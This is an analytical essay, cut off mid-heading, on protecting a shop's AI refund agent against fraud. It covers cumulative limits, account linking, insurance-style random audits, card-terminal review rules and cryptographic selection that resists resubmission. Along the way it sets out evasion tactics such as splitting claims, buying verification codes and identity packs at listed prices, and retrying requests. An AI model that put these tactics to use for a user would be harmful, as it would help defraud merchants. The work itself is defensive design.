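A case in Japan shows how far someone might go in splitting requests across time and accounts. According to Jiji Press' *Nagoya Man Allegedly Placed 1,095 Fraudulent Food Delivery Orders* (2025), police arrested a man on suspicion of getting refunds from the delivery company Demae-can by claiming in its app's chat that his food had not arrived. They allege that he signed up and cancelled his membership once or twice a week from April 2023, and avoided paying about ¥3.7 million (roughly $25,000) for the 1,095 orders, or about ¥3,400 per order. Mothership (2025), citing the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, puts the number of accounts at 124, or about nine orders per account.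 The reports don't say whether staff or software answered the chat, or whether the company had a threshold.

Let *A* be the price of a new account on which the agent will pay claims, *L* the most a user can claim on it before a review, and *k* the dollar value of the effort of making a claim. A single claim for *L* on a new account then earns the user *L* − *k* − *A*. If *L* is $199 and *k* is $20, opening another account is worthwhile if it costs less than $179. To make this unprofitable without raising the price of accounts, the shop would have to lower its cumulative limit to *A* + *k*. If an account cost $1 and each claim took $2 of effort, the limit would have to be $3. A cumulative limit therefore deters users only to the extent that new accounts are expensive or hard to get.

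Cheap accounts also weaken review. In the refund example, a user loses $1,000 if an established account is closed, but only the price of a replacement if a new one is closed. If reviewers catch one false request in three, a false $600 request is worth about $67 on average to a user with an established account and about $400 to a user with a $1 account.

Many companies check new accounts by texting a code to the user's phone. Businesses with thousands of SIM cards sell access to these codes, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of their prices. Over the year to July 2025, a code cost $0.26 on average in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, called the costs "absolutely trivial" (The Star, *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*, 2025).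 When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% with another. Even if a buyer had to pay for the failures, a 21% success rate would only raise the average American price to about $1.24 per successful verification.

Prices were much higher in Japan, at $4.93, and in Australia, at $3.24, because of the cost of SIM cards and rules on photo ID. These prices probably discourage people who need thousands of accounts to spread propaganda, but they would matter less to someone claiming refunds. At the Japanese average, codes for 124 accounts would cost about $610, compared with the $25,000 that the man in Nagoya allegedly avoided paying.

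Criminals sell accounts and documents that would pass if a shop refused automatic refunds to new accounts or asked for proof of identity. RH-ISAC's *Inside the Account Fraud Economy*, published by a security association for retailers and hospitality companies, gives prices for the first quarter of 2026. Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap ‘full identity packs’ undermine biometric security* reports on packs containing an ID scan and a matching selfie. The security company Group-IB found sellers of identity-checked business accounts at European financial technology companies. The last column below assumes $20 of trouble per claim.

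| What the user buys | Reported price | Claims of $199 needed to recover it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code for an Amazon account | $0.12 | 1 | University of Cambridge |
| Hijacked account at a retailer | $2.49 | 1 | RH-ISAC |
| Identity pack | from $30 | 1 | Biometric Update |
| Invented identity with a credit history | about $200 | 2 | RH-ISAC |
| Identity-checked business account | $300–$700 | 2–4 | Group-IB |

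These figures are rough. Except for the Cambridge index, they come from companies that fight financial crime and have an interest in drawing attention to it, and an advertised price doesn't prove that the product works. Still, judging by these prices, requiring verification by text message adds almost nothing to the cost of cheating, while a thorough identity check can add hundreds of dollars.

Even a thorough identity check can fail. In the French scheme that Group-IB describes, fraudsters collect personal details through fake websites, such as one offering mortgage advice, and use those details to open accounts. They contact each victim and talk them through the identity check, presenting it as routine. The company sees a real person with a real document, and the fraudsters take over the account afterwards.

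Hijacked accounts already have a purchase history, so a rule that the agent pays only established customers would not stop them. If the shop catches the false claim and closes the account, the rightful owner loses the stored credit.

### Finding accounts that belong together

A user with four accounts can save money by using the same phone, delivery address and card for all of them, but this also lets the shop recognise them. The shop can store these details for every account, link any two accounts that share a detail, and apply the cumulative limit to the whole group. If all four chairs went to the same address, the second request would bring the group's total to $300 and go to review.

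*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much an attacker can save by using one phone number for several accounts. If a number costs *K* and supports *m* accounts, and each account costs a further *c*, the cost per account is *K*/*m* + *c*, not *K* + *c*. At 2013 and 2014 prices, and assuming that one SIM card supports five accounts, counting the full cost of a number for every account overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Newer prices for verification codes give a range of 1.2 to 4.3.

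Maleki and colleagues also compare ways to remove this saving. When SIM cards cost $0.42, raising the price of verification codes by a cent costs an honest person with one account a cent and costs the attacker nothing, because the attacker buys SIM cards in bulk. Limiting each number to three accounts removes the saving without affecting that honest person. But their calculation doesn't include the limit's effect on people with good reasons to keep more than three accounts on one number.

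Linking accounts has a similar effect. Suppose a usable delivery address costs $40 and each account costs another $1. Four accounts at one address then cost $11 each. If the shop adds up all refunds to an address, the user needs four addresses to get around the limit, and each account costs $41. A false claim of $150 would still be profitable, but less so.

The shop can easily link accounts that belong to different people. People in the same block of flats may have the same street address, and everyone in an office may share an internet connection. Chains of matches make this worse. If Ana shares an address with Ben, and Ben once used Carla's card, a rule that needs only one matching detail would add all three people's requests into one total. Requiring two matching details reduces such mistakes, but also lets dishonest users avoid being linked by disguising fewer details.

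Sometimes the accounts in a group belong to different people. Meituan, a Chinese online retailer, limits how many discounted items each account can buy. *PromoGuardian* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how organisers get around this by giving ordinary customers small rewards, in cash or gifts, to buy oil, milk and beer, which the organisers then resell. In the second half of 2024, Meituan's staff reported 315 cases of promotion abuse involving 5,373 people, an average of 17 per case. Checking identities wouldn't stop this, because the accounts are real and their owners mostly use them for normal shopping.

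Li and colleagues link two customers if they buy the same product on the same day and share at least one other detail, such as where they placed the order, who received it or which promotional link they used. A neural network then looks for suspicious patterns in these links. In tests on Meituan's data, 93.15% of the accounts it flagged belonged to fraudsters. The method relies on fraudsters acting at similar places and times, which they may do less when claiming refunds. Seventeen people buying discounted beer have to act while the discount lasts, but they could spread false refund claims over months.

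Linking also gets less reliable as fraudsters adapt. Group-IB found that fraudsters who opened French accounts from abroad initially gave themselves away by leaving their devices set to a foreign time zone, but later corrected this. They were slower to hide their network connections, and Group-IB could still link a sign-up to a later login from the same range of internet addresses.

### Scoring the pattern of payments

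Banks have a similar problem with launderers who move money through other people's accounts. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding these intermediaries, called smurfs, using only the network of who has paid whom. The method searches for two patterns. In scatter-gather, one account pays many smurfs, who all pay the same destination. In gather-scatter, many accounts pay into one, which then pays many others.

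The method scores each account by looking at its near accounts, with which it has exchanged money directly, and its far accounts, which are one step further away. In a pure scatter-gather pattern, every near account deals with every far account, but accounts within the same group don't deal with each other. The score measures how closely the network fits this pattern:

score = *b* − *w*

Here *b* is the share of possible links between near and far accounts that exist, and *w* is the same share for links within the two groups. The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose A pays B, C and D, and each of them pays E. From A's position, all three links between near and far accounts exist and none exists within a group, so A scores 1. If B also pays C, one of the three possible links among the near accounts exists, and A's score falls to 0.67.

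This is slow on large networks, so Deprez and colleagues first divide the network into closely connected communities and ignore payments between them. In one dataset, the division removed only 4% of the links in scatter-gather patterns but 57% of those in gather-scatter patterns.

They tested the method on 66 artificial networks with planted smurfing. The table gives the average chance that each method ranks a randomly chosen account involved in smurfing above one that isn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. FlowScope is an older method. The decision tree learns from labelled examples and uses the scores of neighbouring accounts.

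| Where the smurfs are | FlowScope | GARG-AML score | GARG-AML with a decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a separate network | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| In new accounts placed between existing ones | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| In existing accounts | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.74 |

The score worked well when the smurfs had no other business, but it was worse than guessing when they were existing customers with payments of their own. Organisers like those at Meituan recruit existing customers like these.

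On two larger simulated datasets from IBM, the score alone reached 0.55 to 0.68 at finding accounts where more than 10% or 50% of payments were laundering. A neural network that also used amounts and other payment details reached 0.96 to 0.97. The score did better, at 0.82 and 0.91, on accounts used almost entirely for laundering. The score is also easier to explain to an investigator than the neural network's output.

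Deprez and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores the size and timing of payments, assumes that money passes through only one layer of smurfs, and needs data on most of the network. In their simulation, a single bank could see on average only 7% of the network around its clients, which was too little for the method to work reliably. Pooling data from the 50 largest banks raised the share to 42% and restored the modest results they had obtained with all the data.

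A shop sees even less than a bank, because it knows where it sent each refund but not whether four customers then passed the money to the same person. Ignoring amounts does at least prevent a user from lowering the score by asking for $86 instead of $199.

### Keeping count when agents are involved

A shop's agent won't know about a customer's earlier conversations unless the shop's software includes them in the text it sends to the language model. The shop should therefore keep the running total in a database outside the model, under the customer's account, and have all its agents use the same one. Otherwise a customer could avoid the limit by reporting one broken chair by chat and the next by email. If an agent can't reach the database, the shop can follow the rule for chip cards and treat the limit as exceeded.

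Many of the limits built into agent products, including AWS's cumulative rules and payment budgets, cover only one session. Fitkin reports in *Prompts Don't Create Control. Systems Do* that Anthropic added session budgets to its own agent service in August 2026. A session that uses up its budget pauses until someone changes the budget. But software that can open a new session with a $100 budget every hour could spend $2,400 a day without exceeding any session's budget.

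An operator also has to decide which total the limit applies to. Fitkin gives the example of a purchasing agent that may not spend more than $500 without approval, which could mean $500 per item, per supplier, per order or for the whole task. Someone who wanted to get around the rule would choose the reading that allowed the most spending.

Repeated and simultaneous requests can make the total wrong. AWS warns that an agent may pay twice if it retries after an unclear response. If the shop counted a retry as a new request, a customer with one $110 refund would appear to have asked for $220 and would have to wait for a review. Giving each request its own number, and keeping that number for retries, prevents this. Simultaneous requests can make the total too low. A user's software could send four requests for $150 each at once, and if the system checked all four before adding any of them to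 the total, it would pay them all. The system has to set aside each amount before it checks the next request.

Legitimate automation can also look like structuring. KPMG's *Your money, their agent* describes agents that search for the best price and make bursts of small purchases at any hour. It advises financial companies to "distinguish healthy automation from micro-structuring", but the warning signs it lists include round-the-clock activity and many small transfers just below a threshold. Timing alone isn't enough to tell the two apart. An agent might buy twelve household items in twelve orders because each was cheapest on a different day, and then return three of them within a minute.

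The subject of the requests is more informative. Three returns from unrelated purchases are probably ordinary shopping, while three claims about parts of the same delivery may be one claim that someone has split. KPMG also suggests identifying the agent separately from its owner, and treats one agent opening several accounts as a warning sign. Identifying agents this way could help a shop link accounts, if agents identified themselves honestly.

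### What honest heavy users lose

A fixed cumulative limit most affects the customers who spend the most, because they make more genuine claims. Suppose 5% of purchases by value lead to a genuine refund and the average refund is $50. A customer who spends $2,000 in 30 days then makes two claims on average, while a customer who spends $200 averages one every 150 days. Four claims of $50 reach the $200 limit. If claims occur independently, the first customer reaches it in about one 30-day period in seven, and the second almost never does.

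Linking accounts adds to the burden. If two such heavy buyers live together and the shop adds up their refunds, the total reaches the limit in about 57% of periods. A customer whose refund is delayed may never find out that someone else's claims caused the delay.

The shop could restart the total whenever a reviewer approves a claim, as chip cards restart their count after a successful online payment. A heavy buyer would then face one review, rather than a review of every further claim until the old ones passed out of the window. However, a dishonest user could submit a genuine claim, wait for approval and then claim another $199 without review.

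It could also let the limit grow with what a customer has bought and kept. If the limit were 10% of the past year's purchases, a customer would need to have kept $2,000 worth of goods to claim $200 without review. This would suit heavy buyers and make new accounts nearly useless for false claims, but new customers with genuine complaints would have to wait for review. Hijacked accounts would also become more valuable, because a thief would get the owner's higher limit.

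## Reviewing requests at random below the threshold

A user who keeps every request and every running total below the shop's limits never faces a human reviewer. The shop could change this by also sending a random selection of small requests to review. The reasoning comes mainly from economic models of insurance, in which an insurer must decide which claims are worth the cost of checking.

### Which claims an insurer should check

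*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) describes insurance in which only the policyholder knows the size of a loss, and anyone else can find out only through a costly check. The policyholder and the insurer agree in advance which claims to verify and how much the insurer will pay.

If the insurer paid $100 for some unverified claims and $150 for others, everyone would report a loss that pays $150. The insurer therefore has to pay the same amount for all unverified claims, and anyone who wants more must have the claim verified. Verification is expensive, so the insurer saves it for large losses, where the payout matters most to the policyholder. The result is an ordinary deductible, in which people bear small losses themselves and the insurer verifies every claim for a larger one. Nobody gains by lying, because the insurer would find out.

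A refund agent with a $200 threshold also has a human check every large request. But below $200 the shop pays different amounts without checking, which Townsend's argument rules out because it tempts users to ask for $199. To remove that temptation while keeping a fixed threshold, the shop would have to pay the same amount for every unreviewed claim, which in practice means paying nothing without a review.

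Townsend also found a weakness in the fixed rule. In the example, someone's income turns out to be either high or low, and they owe less when it is low. Under the fixed rule, every report of low income is checked, and a liar loses everything. That threat is stronger than needed to deter lying, so a few low reports could go unchecked, which would save both sides the cost of those checks. Townsend called this "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme" but didn't work out the best random rule in general.

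Mookherjee and Png later studied random audits in more detail. *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* (Boyer, 2001) summarises their result as showing that random auditing can keep people just as honest as a fixed rule and costs less.

The saving depends on the penalty. Townsend noted that an insurer would hardly ever need to check claims if the punishment for lying were severe enough. A shop can't easily do more than close an account, and a harsher penalty would also fall on honest customers whose claims a reviewer wrongly rejects. Boyer similarly objects to Mookherjee and Png's assumption that the contract sets the penalty, arguing that the legal system sets it in practice.

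### Whether the operator will keep checking

These models assume that the insurer does what it announced. Picard (1996), in *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud*, asked what happens if the insurer can't credibly promise to do so. As Lang and Wambach explain, when an insurer announces many audits, policyholders file few false claims. But then most audits find nothing, and the insurer would rather skip them. Policyholders can foresee this, so they don't believe the announcement.

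The refund example shows how tempting it is to cut reviews that work. A review costs $6. If 5% of $190 requests are false and reviewers recognise them all, each review saves $9.50 on average. If the reviews work so well that only 0.5% of requests are false, each one saves $0.95 but still costs $6, and a manager who looks only at those figures will cut the programme. False requests will then return. Reviews pay for themselves again once about 3.2% of requests are false (6/190), so fraud would tend to settle near that level instead of disappearing.

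In Picard's model, honest policyholders bear the cost of this failure, and that cost can be large enough to shut down the insurance market. A shop in that position might stop offering instant refunds. Picard suggests having an agency shared by insurers pay for audits, so that no insurer saves money by skipping an audit.

*Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) concludes that an insurer should investigate some claims even when it expects to lose money on the investigation, because the prospect of investigation deters other people from fraud. The paper therefore advises against running the investigation unit as a profit centre. A fixed bonus for each fraudster caught would also be a mistake, because investigators would concentrate on the kinds of customer where they succeed most often and neglect the others, even though checking those customers also deters fraud.

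An AI agent makes part of this promise easier to keep. Code can select requests at random and send them to a human, so nobody has to decide each time whether a review is worth $6. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that random audit policies are hard to enforce because it is hard to tell whether the auditor follows them. A log of every selection would let an outsider check that the shop reviewed 5% of its small requests. It wouldn't show whether the reviewers looked carefully, and a manager could still lower the rate.

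### How often to review

If reviewers recognise every false request, a false request for *x* is worth *x* − *a*(*x*) × (*x* + *F*) on average, as before. Setting this to zero and solving for *a*(*x*) gives the lowest review probability that removes the gain:

*a*(*x*) ≥ *x*/(*x* + *F*)

At the hypothetical shop, where *F* is $1,000, this is 16.7% for a $200 request and 4.8% for a $50 request. The shop could therefore deter a user who cares only about money while leaving more than four in five small requests to the agent.

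The insurance audits and Yan's experiment suggest that reviewers miss some false requests. If they recognise only a share *q* of the false requests they review, a user who submits one gets caught with probability *q* × *a*(*x*), so the shop has to divide the review probability it would otherwise need by *q*.

| Amount requested | *F* = $1,000, reviewers catch all | *F* = $1,000, reviewers catch one in three | *F* = $100, reviewers catch all |
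|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 4.8% | 14.3% | 33.3% |
| $100 | 9.1% | 27.3% | 50.0% |
| $150 | 13.0% | 39.1% | 60.0% |
| $200 | 16.7% | 50.0% | 66.7% |

When reviewers catch one false request in three, the formula gives a review rate of 100% at $500. Above that amount, even reviewing every request wouldn't remove the gain from a false one, so the shop would have to improve its reviews or raise the penalty.

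Random review also does little against disposable accounts. If losing an account costs a user only $1, the shop would have to review 98% of $50 requests to deter abuse. It therefore also needs the measures against cheap accounts, or it could limit automatic refunds to customers whose accounts are valuable to them.

Dionne and colleagues derive the same kind of deterrence condition, but allow for people who dislike risk or feel bad about lying. Such people are easier to deter, so the rates in the table are higher than needed for most users. A shop also may not want to deter everyone. *Insurance Claims Fraud*, a study in an actuarial journal, finds that eliminating all fraud doesn't always minimise an insurer's costs. If only a handful of users would lie for $50, paying them may be cheaper than reviewing one in twenty requests.

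### When splitting a claim doesn't help

Random review has to work against users who split their claims too. Suppose someone splits a claim for *x* + *y* into two requests, and the shop decides independently whether to review each. The chance that nobody reviews either part is (1 − *a*(*x*)) × (1 − *a*(*y*)). For a single request, it is 1 − *a*(*x* + *y*). Splitting doesn't lower the chance of a review if

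(1 − *a*(*x*)) × (1 − *a*(*y*)) ≤ 1 − *a*(*x* + *y*)

Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Let *r*(*x*) = −ln(1 − *a*(*x*)), which is zero when the shop never reviews a request and grows without limit as review becomes certain. The condition then becomes

*r*(*x* + *y*) ≤ *r*(*x*) + *r*(*y*)

So if *r* for a whole claim is no more than the sum of *r* for its parts, however the user divides it, splitting the claim never lowers the chance that at least part of it goes to review.

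A fixed threshold fails this test. For two requests of $150, *r* is zero each time, but for one request of $300 it is infinite. A flat rate passes, because each extra request adds another chance of review. Between these lies a rule for which splitting makes no difference:

1 − *a*(*x*) = exp(−*λx*)

Here *r*(*x*) = *λx*, so the values of *r* for the parts of a claim always add up to the value for the whole claim. The constant *λ* (lambda) sets how quickly the chance of review rises with the amount. To review 16.7% of $200 requests, the shop would set *λ* to about 0.00091 per dollar.

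The table shows the chance that at least one part of a false $600 claim goes to review. The last row uses a version of the rule in chip-card terminals.

| Review rule | One request for $600 | Four for $150 | Twelve for $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of $200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Flat rate of 10% | 10% | 34% | 72% |
| 1 − exp(−*λx*) | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| *x*/(*x* + $1,000) | 38% | 43% | 44% |
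| Card-terminal rule with a $200 limit | 100% | 82% | 46% |

A flat 10% review rate passes the test but is still a bad rule, because a user does best by making a single false request for $600, which gains $440 on average. Reviewing with probability *x*/(*x* + *F*) is better because it removes the gain from a single false request and makes splitting slightly riskier.

Under the exponential rule, splitting a request doesn't change the chance of a review, but the user may already have received some of the money when the review comes. With the value of *λ* above, a user who makes a single false request for $600 loses about $74 on average, whereas one who makes four false requests for $150 each, stopping if one is caught, gains about $10. The shop can fix this by having the reviewer check the account's earlier refunds and recover any false ones. The user who splits the request then loses $74 on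 average as well.

If the shop keeps its $200 threshold and reviews only some of the smaller requests, it will always fail the test, because splitting a $600 claim turns a certain review into a possible one. That does no harm if users already lose on average from each small request, because splitting the claim into twelve such requests would still leave them with a loss on average.

### Sampling dollars instead of requests

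Accountants use a similar method, called monetary-unit sampling, to choose which items in a company's books to check. According to the National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells developed it with the Princeton statistician Frederick Stephan and described the work to other statisticians in 1963. The usual methods failed when a sample contained no errors, which is common because most entries are correct.

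The auditor treats every dollar in the books as a separate unit. The auditor adds up the items one after another, picks dollars at a fixed interval, such as every thousandth dollar, and checks each item that contains a chosen dollar. At that interval, a $150 item has a 15% chance of selection, a $600 item has a 60% chance, and every item larger than $1,000 is certain to be checked.

If a user's four $150 requests were next to each other in the list, they would cover the same $600 as one large request, and the chance that the auditor picks at least one would still be 60%. But if the shop made a separate random choice for each request at 15%, the chance would be only 48%. The exponential rule avoids this problem because it treats every dollar as having the same small, independent chance of being picked, so the chance of missing all of them depends only on how many there are.

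Auditors sample at random mainly to estimate errors in existing books, rather than to deter people who can choose the amounts. A shop also needs this estimate, because it has no other direct way to find out how many false requests its agent pays. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an American auditing standard, every item in the group being sampled should have an opportunity to be selected. A shop that reviews nothing below $200 gives those requests no such opportunity, so it can't learn from its reviews how many of them are false.

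In the standard's example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000 and projects a total of $60,000. If the chance of review depends on the amount, the shop has to weight each false request it finds by dividing its amount by its review rate. A false $150 request found at a 35% review rate represents about $429 of false requests, while a false $40 request found at a 5% rate represents $800. The shop also has to allow for what its reviewers miss. PCAOB warns that auditors can fail to recognise a misstatement in a document they have examined, and a larger sample doesn't prevent this.

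### The rule in card terminals

Card payments already combine a fixed threshold with random review below it. A terminal that follows the EMVCo standard uses a log to catch split purchases. It also picks some payments below the floor limit at random and sends them to the bank, and it is more likely to pick payments closer to the limit.

The payment system chooses a low rate, a high rate and an amount at which the rate starts to rise. Suppose the floor limit is $200, the rates are 5% and 50%, and the rise starts at $50. Every payment below $50 has a 5% chance of going to the bank. Between $50 and $200, the chance rises in a straight line towards 50%. A $150 payment is two-thirds of the way from $50 to $200, so its rate is two-thirds of the way from 5% to 50%:

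5% + (150 − 50)/(200 − 50) × (50% − 5%) = 35%

The terminal draws a whole number from 1 to 99 and sends the payment to the bank if the number is 35 or less.

If a refund agent used the same rule, a request for $199 would go to a human about half the time, so bunching just below the threshold would be a poor strategy. Splitting $600 into four requests for $150 would lead to at least one review 82% of the time. Splitting it into thirteen requests for about $46 would do so only 49% of the time, because each would have the minimum 5% chance of review. The best split is twelve requests for exactly $50, with a 46% chance of at least one review.

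The minimum rate therefore matters more than the high rate near the limit. With a $1,000 penalty and reviewers who catch every false request they review, a 5% minimum is barely enough, since a user who submits a false $50 request loses $2.50 on average. If reviewers caught only one in three, the user would gain $32.50 on average. A shop with those reviewers would have to raise the minimum to at least 14.3%.

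The card standard specifies the procedure but doesn't report how much fraud it prevents. Card payments also differ from refund requests in how long a check takes. The bank's computer can answer within seconds, so an honest cardholder may not notice that the terminal has selected a payment, but a customer requesting a refund may have to wait for a person to review the request.

### Users who try again

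These calculations assume that a user can't avoid a review after learning about it. Suppose the agent replies to a $150 request that a colleague will check it, and the user withdraws the request and submits it again. If the shop makes a new random choice each time, the second attempt has a 65% chance of going through without review. The chance of being selected three times in a row is about 4%. A user's software could keep resubmitting the request until the agent paid, and even a 50% review rate would hardly slow it down.

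The shop can prevent this by making one random choice per claim and keeping it. For instance, the software can use a standard cryptographic function to turn the order number and a secret key into a number between 0 and 1, then send the request to review if that number is below *a*(*x*). Nobody can predict the number without the key, and the same order and key always produce the same number, even if the customer rewords the story or starts a new session.

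Users could still try to avoid review by changing the amount. Suppose an order's number is 0.20. Under the card-terminal rule, a $150 request goes to review because 0.20 is below 0.35. If the user withdraws it and asks for $99 instead, the review rate falls to just under 0.20 and the agent pays without review. The shop should therefore record that it has selected the order for review, and complete the review even if the user withdraws or reduces the claim.

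If a whole order shares one number, the four $150 requests for broken chairs would either all go to review or all pass, and the chance of a review would fall from 82% to 35%. The software can avoid this by comparing the order's number with the review rate for the total the user has claimed on that order so far. The second chair brings that total to $300, which is above the threshold, so the request goes to review anyway. If the shop used *x*/(*x* + $1,000) for all amounts, claims for all four chairs would have the same 38% chance of review as a single $600 claim. Requests on different orders would still get separate numbers. The random choice, like the threshold itself, belongs in code outside the language model.

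### Why users can know the rule

A user who knows that the shop reviews 13% of $150 requests still can't tell whether a particular request will be reviewed, as they could with a fixed threshold. If the rates are high enough to make false requests unprofitable at every amount, even reading the whole rule doesn't help a user cheat, so there is no point in searching for the limit with valid requests or buying information from an employee.

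The key has to stay secret, but very few employees need access to it, whereas reviewers can work out a threshold from their cases. If the key leaks, the shop can replace it for future orders without changing the rule.

Publishing the review rates could even help deter false claims. In one version of their model, Dionne and colleagues assume that policyholders don't know how often the insurer checks claims and estimate the rate partly from cases they have heard about. More audits still deter fraud in this version, but only to the extent that people hear about them. At a 5% review rate, there is a 60% chance that none of ten false claims goes to review, and someone who heard about those ten might conclude that the shop never checks. Publishing how many small requests the shop reviewed last quarter would correct that impression and make it harder for managers to quietly stop reviewing.

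Lang and Wambach, however, suggest that uncertainty about the audit rate can discourage fraud, since some people dislike a risk more when they don't know the odds. An insurer may therefore prefer not to commit to a rate. This argument depends on how users feel about uncertainty, whereas the case for publishing a sufficiently high rate depends only on their caring about losing money.

Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, tested whether a higher risk of random audits changes behaviour. Brazil's federal auditors draw lots to decide which municipalities to inspect. In 2009 they randomly chose 120 municipalities and told them that about a quarter of the group would be audited a year later. This raised their audit risk about 20 percentage points above that of other municipalities. Irregularities in local purchasing became less common, but Zamboni and Litschig found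 no clear effect on the quality of local health care or on compliance with the rules of Bolsa Família, a cash benefit for poor families.

The experiment is good evidence that officials respond to a known risk of random audits, even when most of them won't be audited. It is less useful for setting a refund agent's review rate, because officials have jobs and reputations to lose. An anonymous customer who can open another account for $1 may not care about being caught. The mixed results also suggest that audits reduce some kinds of misconduct much more than others.

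### Limited time for reviews

Random review takes less work than lowering the threshold. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from $200 to $50 raised reviews from 40 to 200 a day, so 160 requests a day lie between the two amounts. Suppose they average $100, and that another 240 requests a day average $25. Reviewing each request for amount *x* with probability *x*/(*x* + $1,000) would add about 20 reviews a day, for a total of about 60. One employee would have eight minutes for each case, compared with less than two and a half at the lower threshold.

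If reviewers caught only one false request in three, the shop would need about 60 extra reviews instead of 20, and the time per case would fall below five minutes. Hurried reviewers may miss more false requests, which would require yet more reviews. Spending longer on fewer cases can therefore deter users with less total reviewer time than raising the review rate.

Some shops won't have enough reviewers to check requests at the rate they need. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study someone who divides a resource among several people but can check only a fixed number of claims. In the best arrangement they find, random audits target people who claim more than a certain amount, and the allocations also change to give people less reason to lie. A shop could similarly concentrate its reviews on requests above $50 and offer a replacement instead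 of cash for smaller ones, since a replacement is worth less to someone who only wanted money.

Random selection also means reviewing mostly honest people. If 3% of small requests are false, about 97 of every 100 reviewed will be genuine. Insurers usually try to avoid this by investigating claims with warning signs, such as a car that looks too expensive for its owner's income. Dionne and colleagues show that this can work like random auditing. The insurer follows a fixed rule, but policyholders can't fully control which warning signs their claims will show, so to them an investigation is a matter of chance.

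They estimated the best rule for a large European car insurer, where about 8% of claims were fraudulent, the average claim cost €1,284 and an investigation cost €280. Under that rule, the insurer would investigate 9.23% of claims, including 67% of the fraudulent ones and 4% of the honest ones, and would save about €21 million on roughly 500,000 claims. Random selection at the same rate would catch about 9% of the fraud. The estimate treats all suspected fraud as real and assumes that investigators never make mistakes. It also leaves out deterrence, which could make the savings larger.

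A shop could use both methods, examining every request with clear warning signs and a random selection of the others. The random reviews would find false requests that lack these signs, including those from users who have learned what the signs are.

### Delay for honest customers

For an honest customer, selection mostly means waiting. With a $1,000 penalty and perfect reviewers, a customer who makes twelve genuine $50 claims in a year has about a 44% chance of at least one review. Lowering the threshold to $50 instead would delay all twelve refunds. The random rule causes less delay overall, but two customers with the same claim may get different treatment, and the one who has to wait may feel accused. The agent can explain that the selection was random, if this is true.

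Reviewers' mistakes are more serious. Suppose they wrongly judge 1% of genuine claims to be false. At a 13% review rate, about 1 in 770 honest customers claiming $150 would lose both the refund and an account worth $1,000. A shop should let customers appeal before it closes an account, even though this makes the penalty slower and less certain.

Mookherjee and Png's model includes a reward for people whom an audit finds honest. A shop could add $5 in credit to a refund that a random review had delayed. At 20 such reviews a day, this would cost up to $100. The credit has to be small, or people would start making requests hoping to be selected.

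The shop could also pay first and review afterwards. A dishonest user who was caught would keep the refund and lose only the account, so a false request for *x* would be worth *x* − *a*(*x*) × *F*. The shop would have to review at least *x*/*F* of requests, which is 20% at $200 and 5% at $50. These rates are only slightly higher than the 16.7% and 4.8% needed when the shop reviews before paying. Honest customers wouldn't have to wait, and users couldn't withdraw a request selected for review, because they wouldn't know about the review until it was over.

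This works only if the account is worth more to the user than the refund. The shop would have to check a request from a new account that cost $1 before paying it, so new customers would wait more often than established ones, who could get the money at once.

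## Keeping review unpredictable over time

The review rates calculated for the refund example assume that reviewers keep catching the same share of false requests. That share may fall, because people who go through a review learn what reviewers check. A customer who has to send a second photograph showing the parcel's label will have one ready next time. If enough users learn this, a review rate that deterred false requests in January may be too low by June.

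Users also learn how often reviews happen, and when. Field experiments with fish sellers in Chile and drunk drivers in India have measured how quickly people learn such patterns and how they respond.

### How a seller learns from inspections

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, model a market vendor who decides each day whether to sell hake openly, sell it secretly or not sell it at all. The vendor doesn't know how often inspectors come, and estimates the chance of a visit from experience:

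*b* = (*α*₀ + *Y*)/(*α*₀ + *α*₁ + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of days so far and *Y* is the number of visits. The constants describe the vendor's initial belief, as if the vendor had already seen *α*₀ days with a visit and *α*₁ days without one.

Each visit also makes the vendor better at hiding fish. Let *g*(*Y*) be the chance that a vendor who hides the hake avoids a fine when an inspector comes. It rises with the number of visits but never reaches 1. If hake brings in *v* a day, the fine is Ω and hiding costs *c*, then selling openly is worth *v* − *b*Ω, and selling secretly is worth *v* − *b*Ω(1 − *g*) − *c*. The vendor chooses whichever is worth more, or stops selling if both are negative.

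Suppose hake brings in $10 a day, the fine is $200 and hiding costs $2. The vendor starts with *α*₀ = 1 and *α*₁ = 49, which puts the estimated chance of a visit at 2%. Inspectors then come on three days out of every ten. After ten days, the vendor's estimate is (1 + 3)/(1 + 49 + 10), or 6.7%. The values of *g* in the table are invented.

| Days | Visits | Estimated chance of a visit | Chance that hiding works | Selling openly | Selling secretly | Choice |
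|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0% | about 0% | $6.00 | $4.00 | Sell openly |
| 10 | 3 | 6.7% | 10% | −$3.33 | −$4.00 | Stop |
| 20 | 6 | 10.0% | 70% | −$10.00 | $2.00 | Sell secretly |

By day 20, the vendor expects more visits than ever but has started selling again. If the vendor got no better at hiding after that, it would stop selling for good once the estimate passed 13.3%. That would take about 34 days, and the ban is over by then.

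More frequent visits can therefore work better at first, worse for a while, and better again in the end. In one of Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's simulations, a vendor faces inspections on either 50% or 30% of days. The higher rate prevents fewer sales than the lower one between about day 12 and day 24, when the vendor has learned to hide fish but doesn't yet realise how often inspectors come.

### Fish markets in Chile

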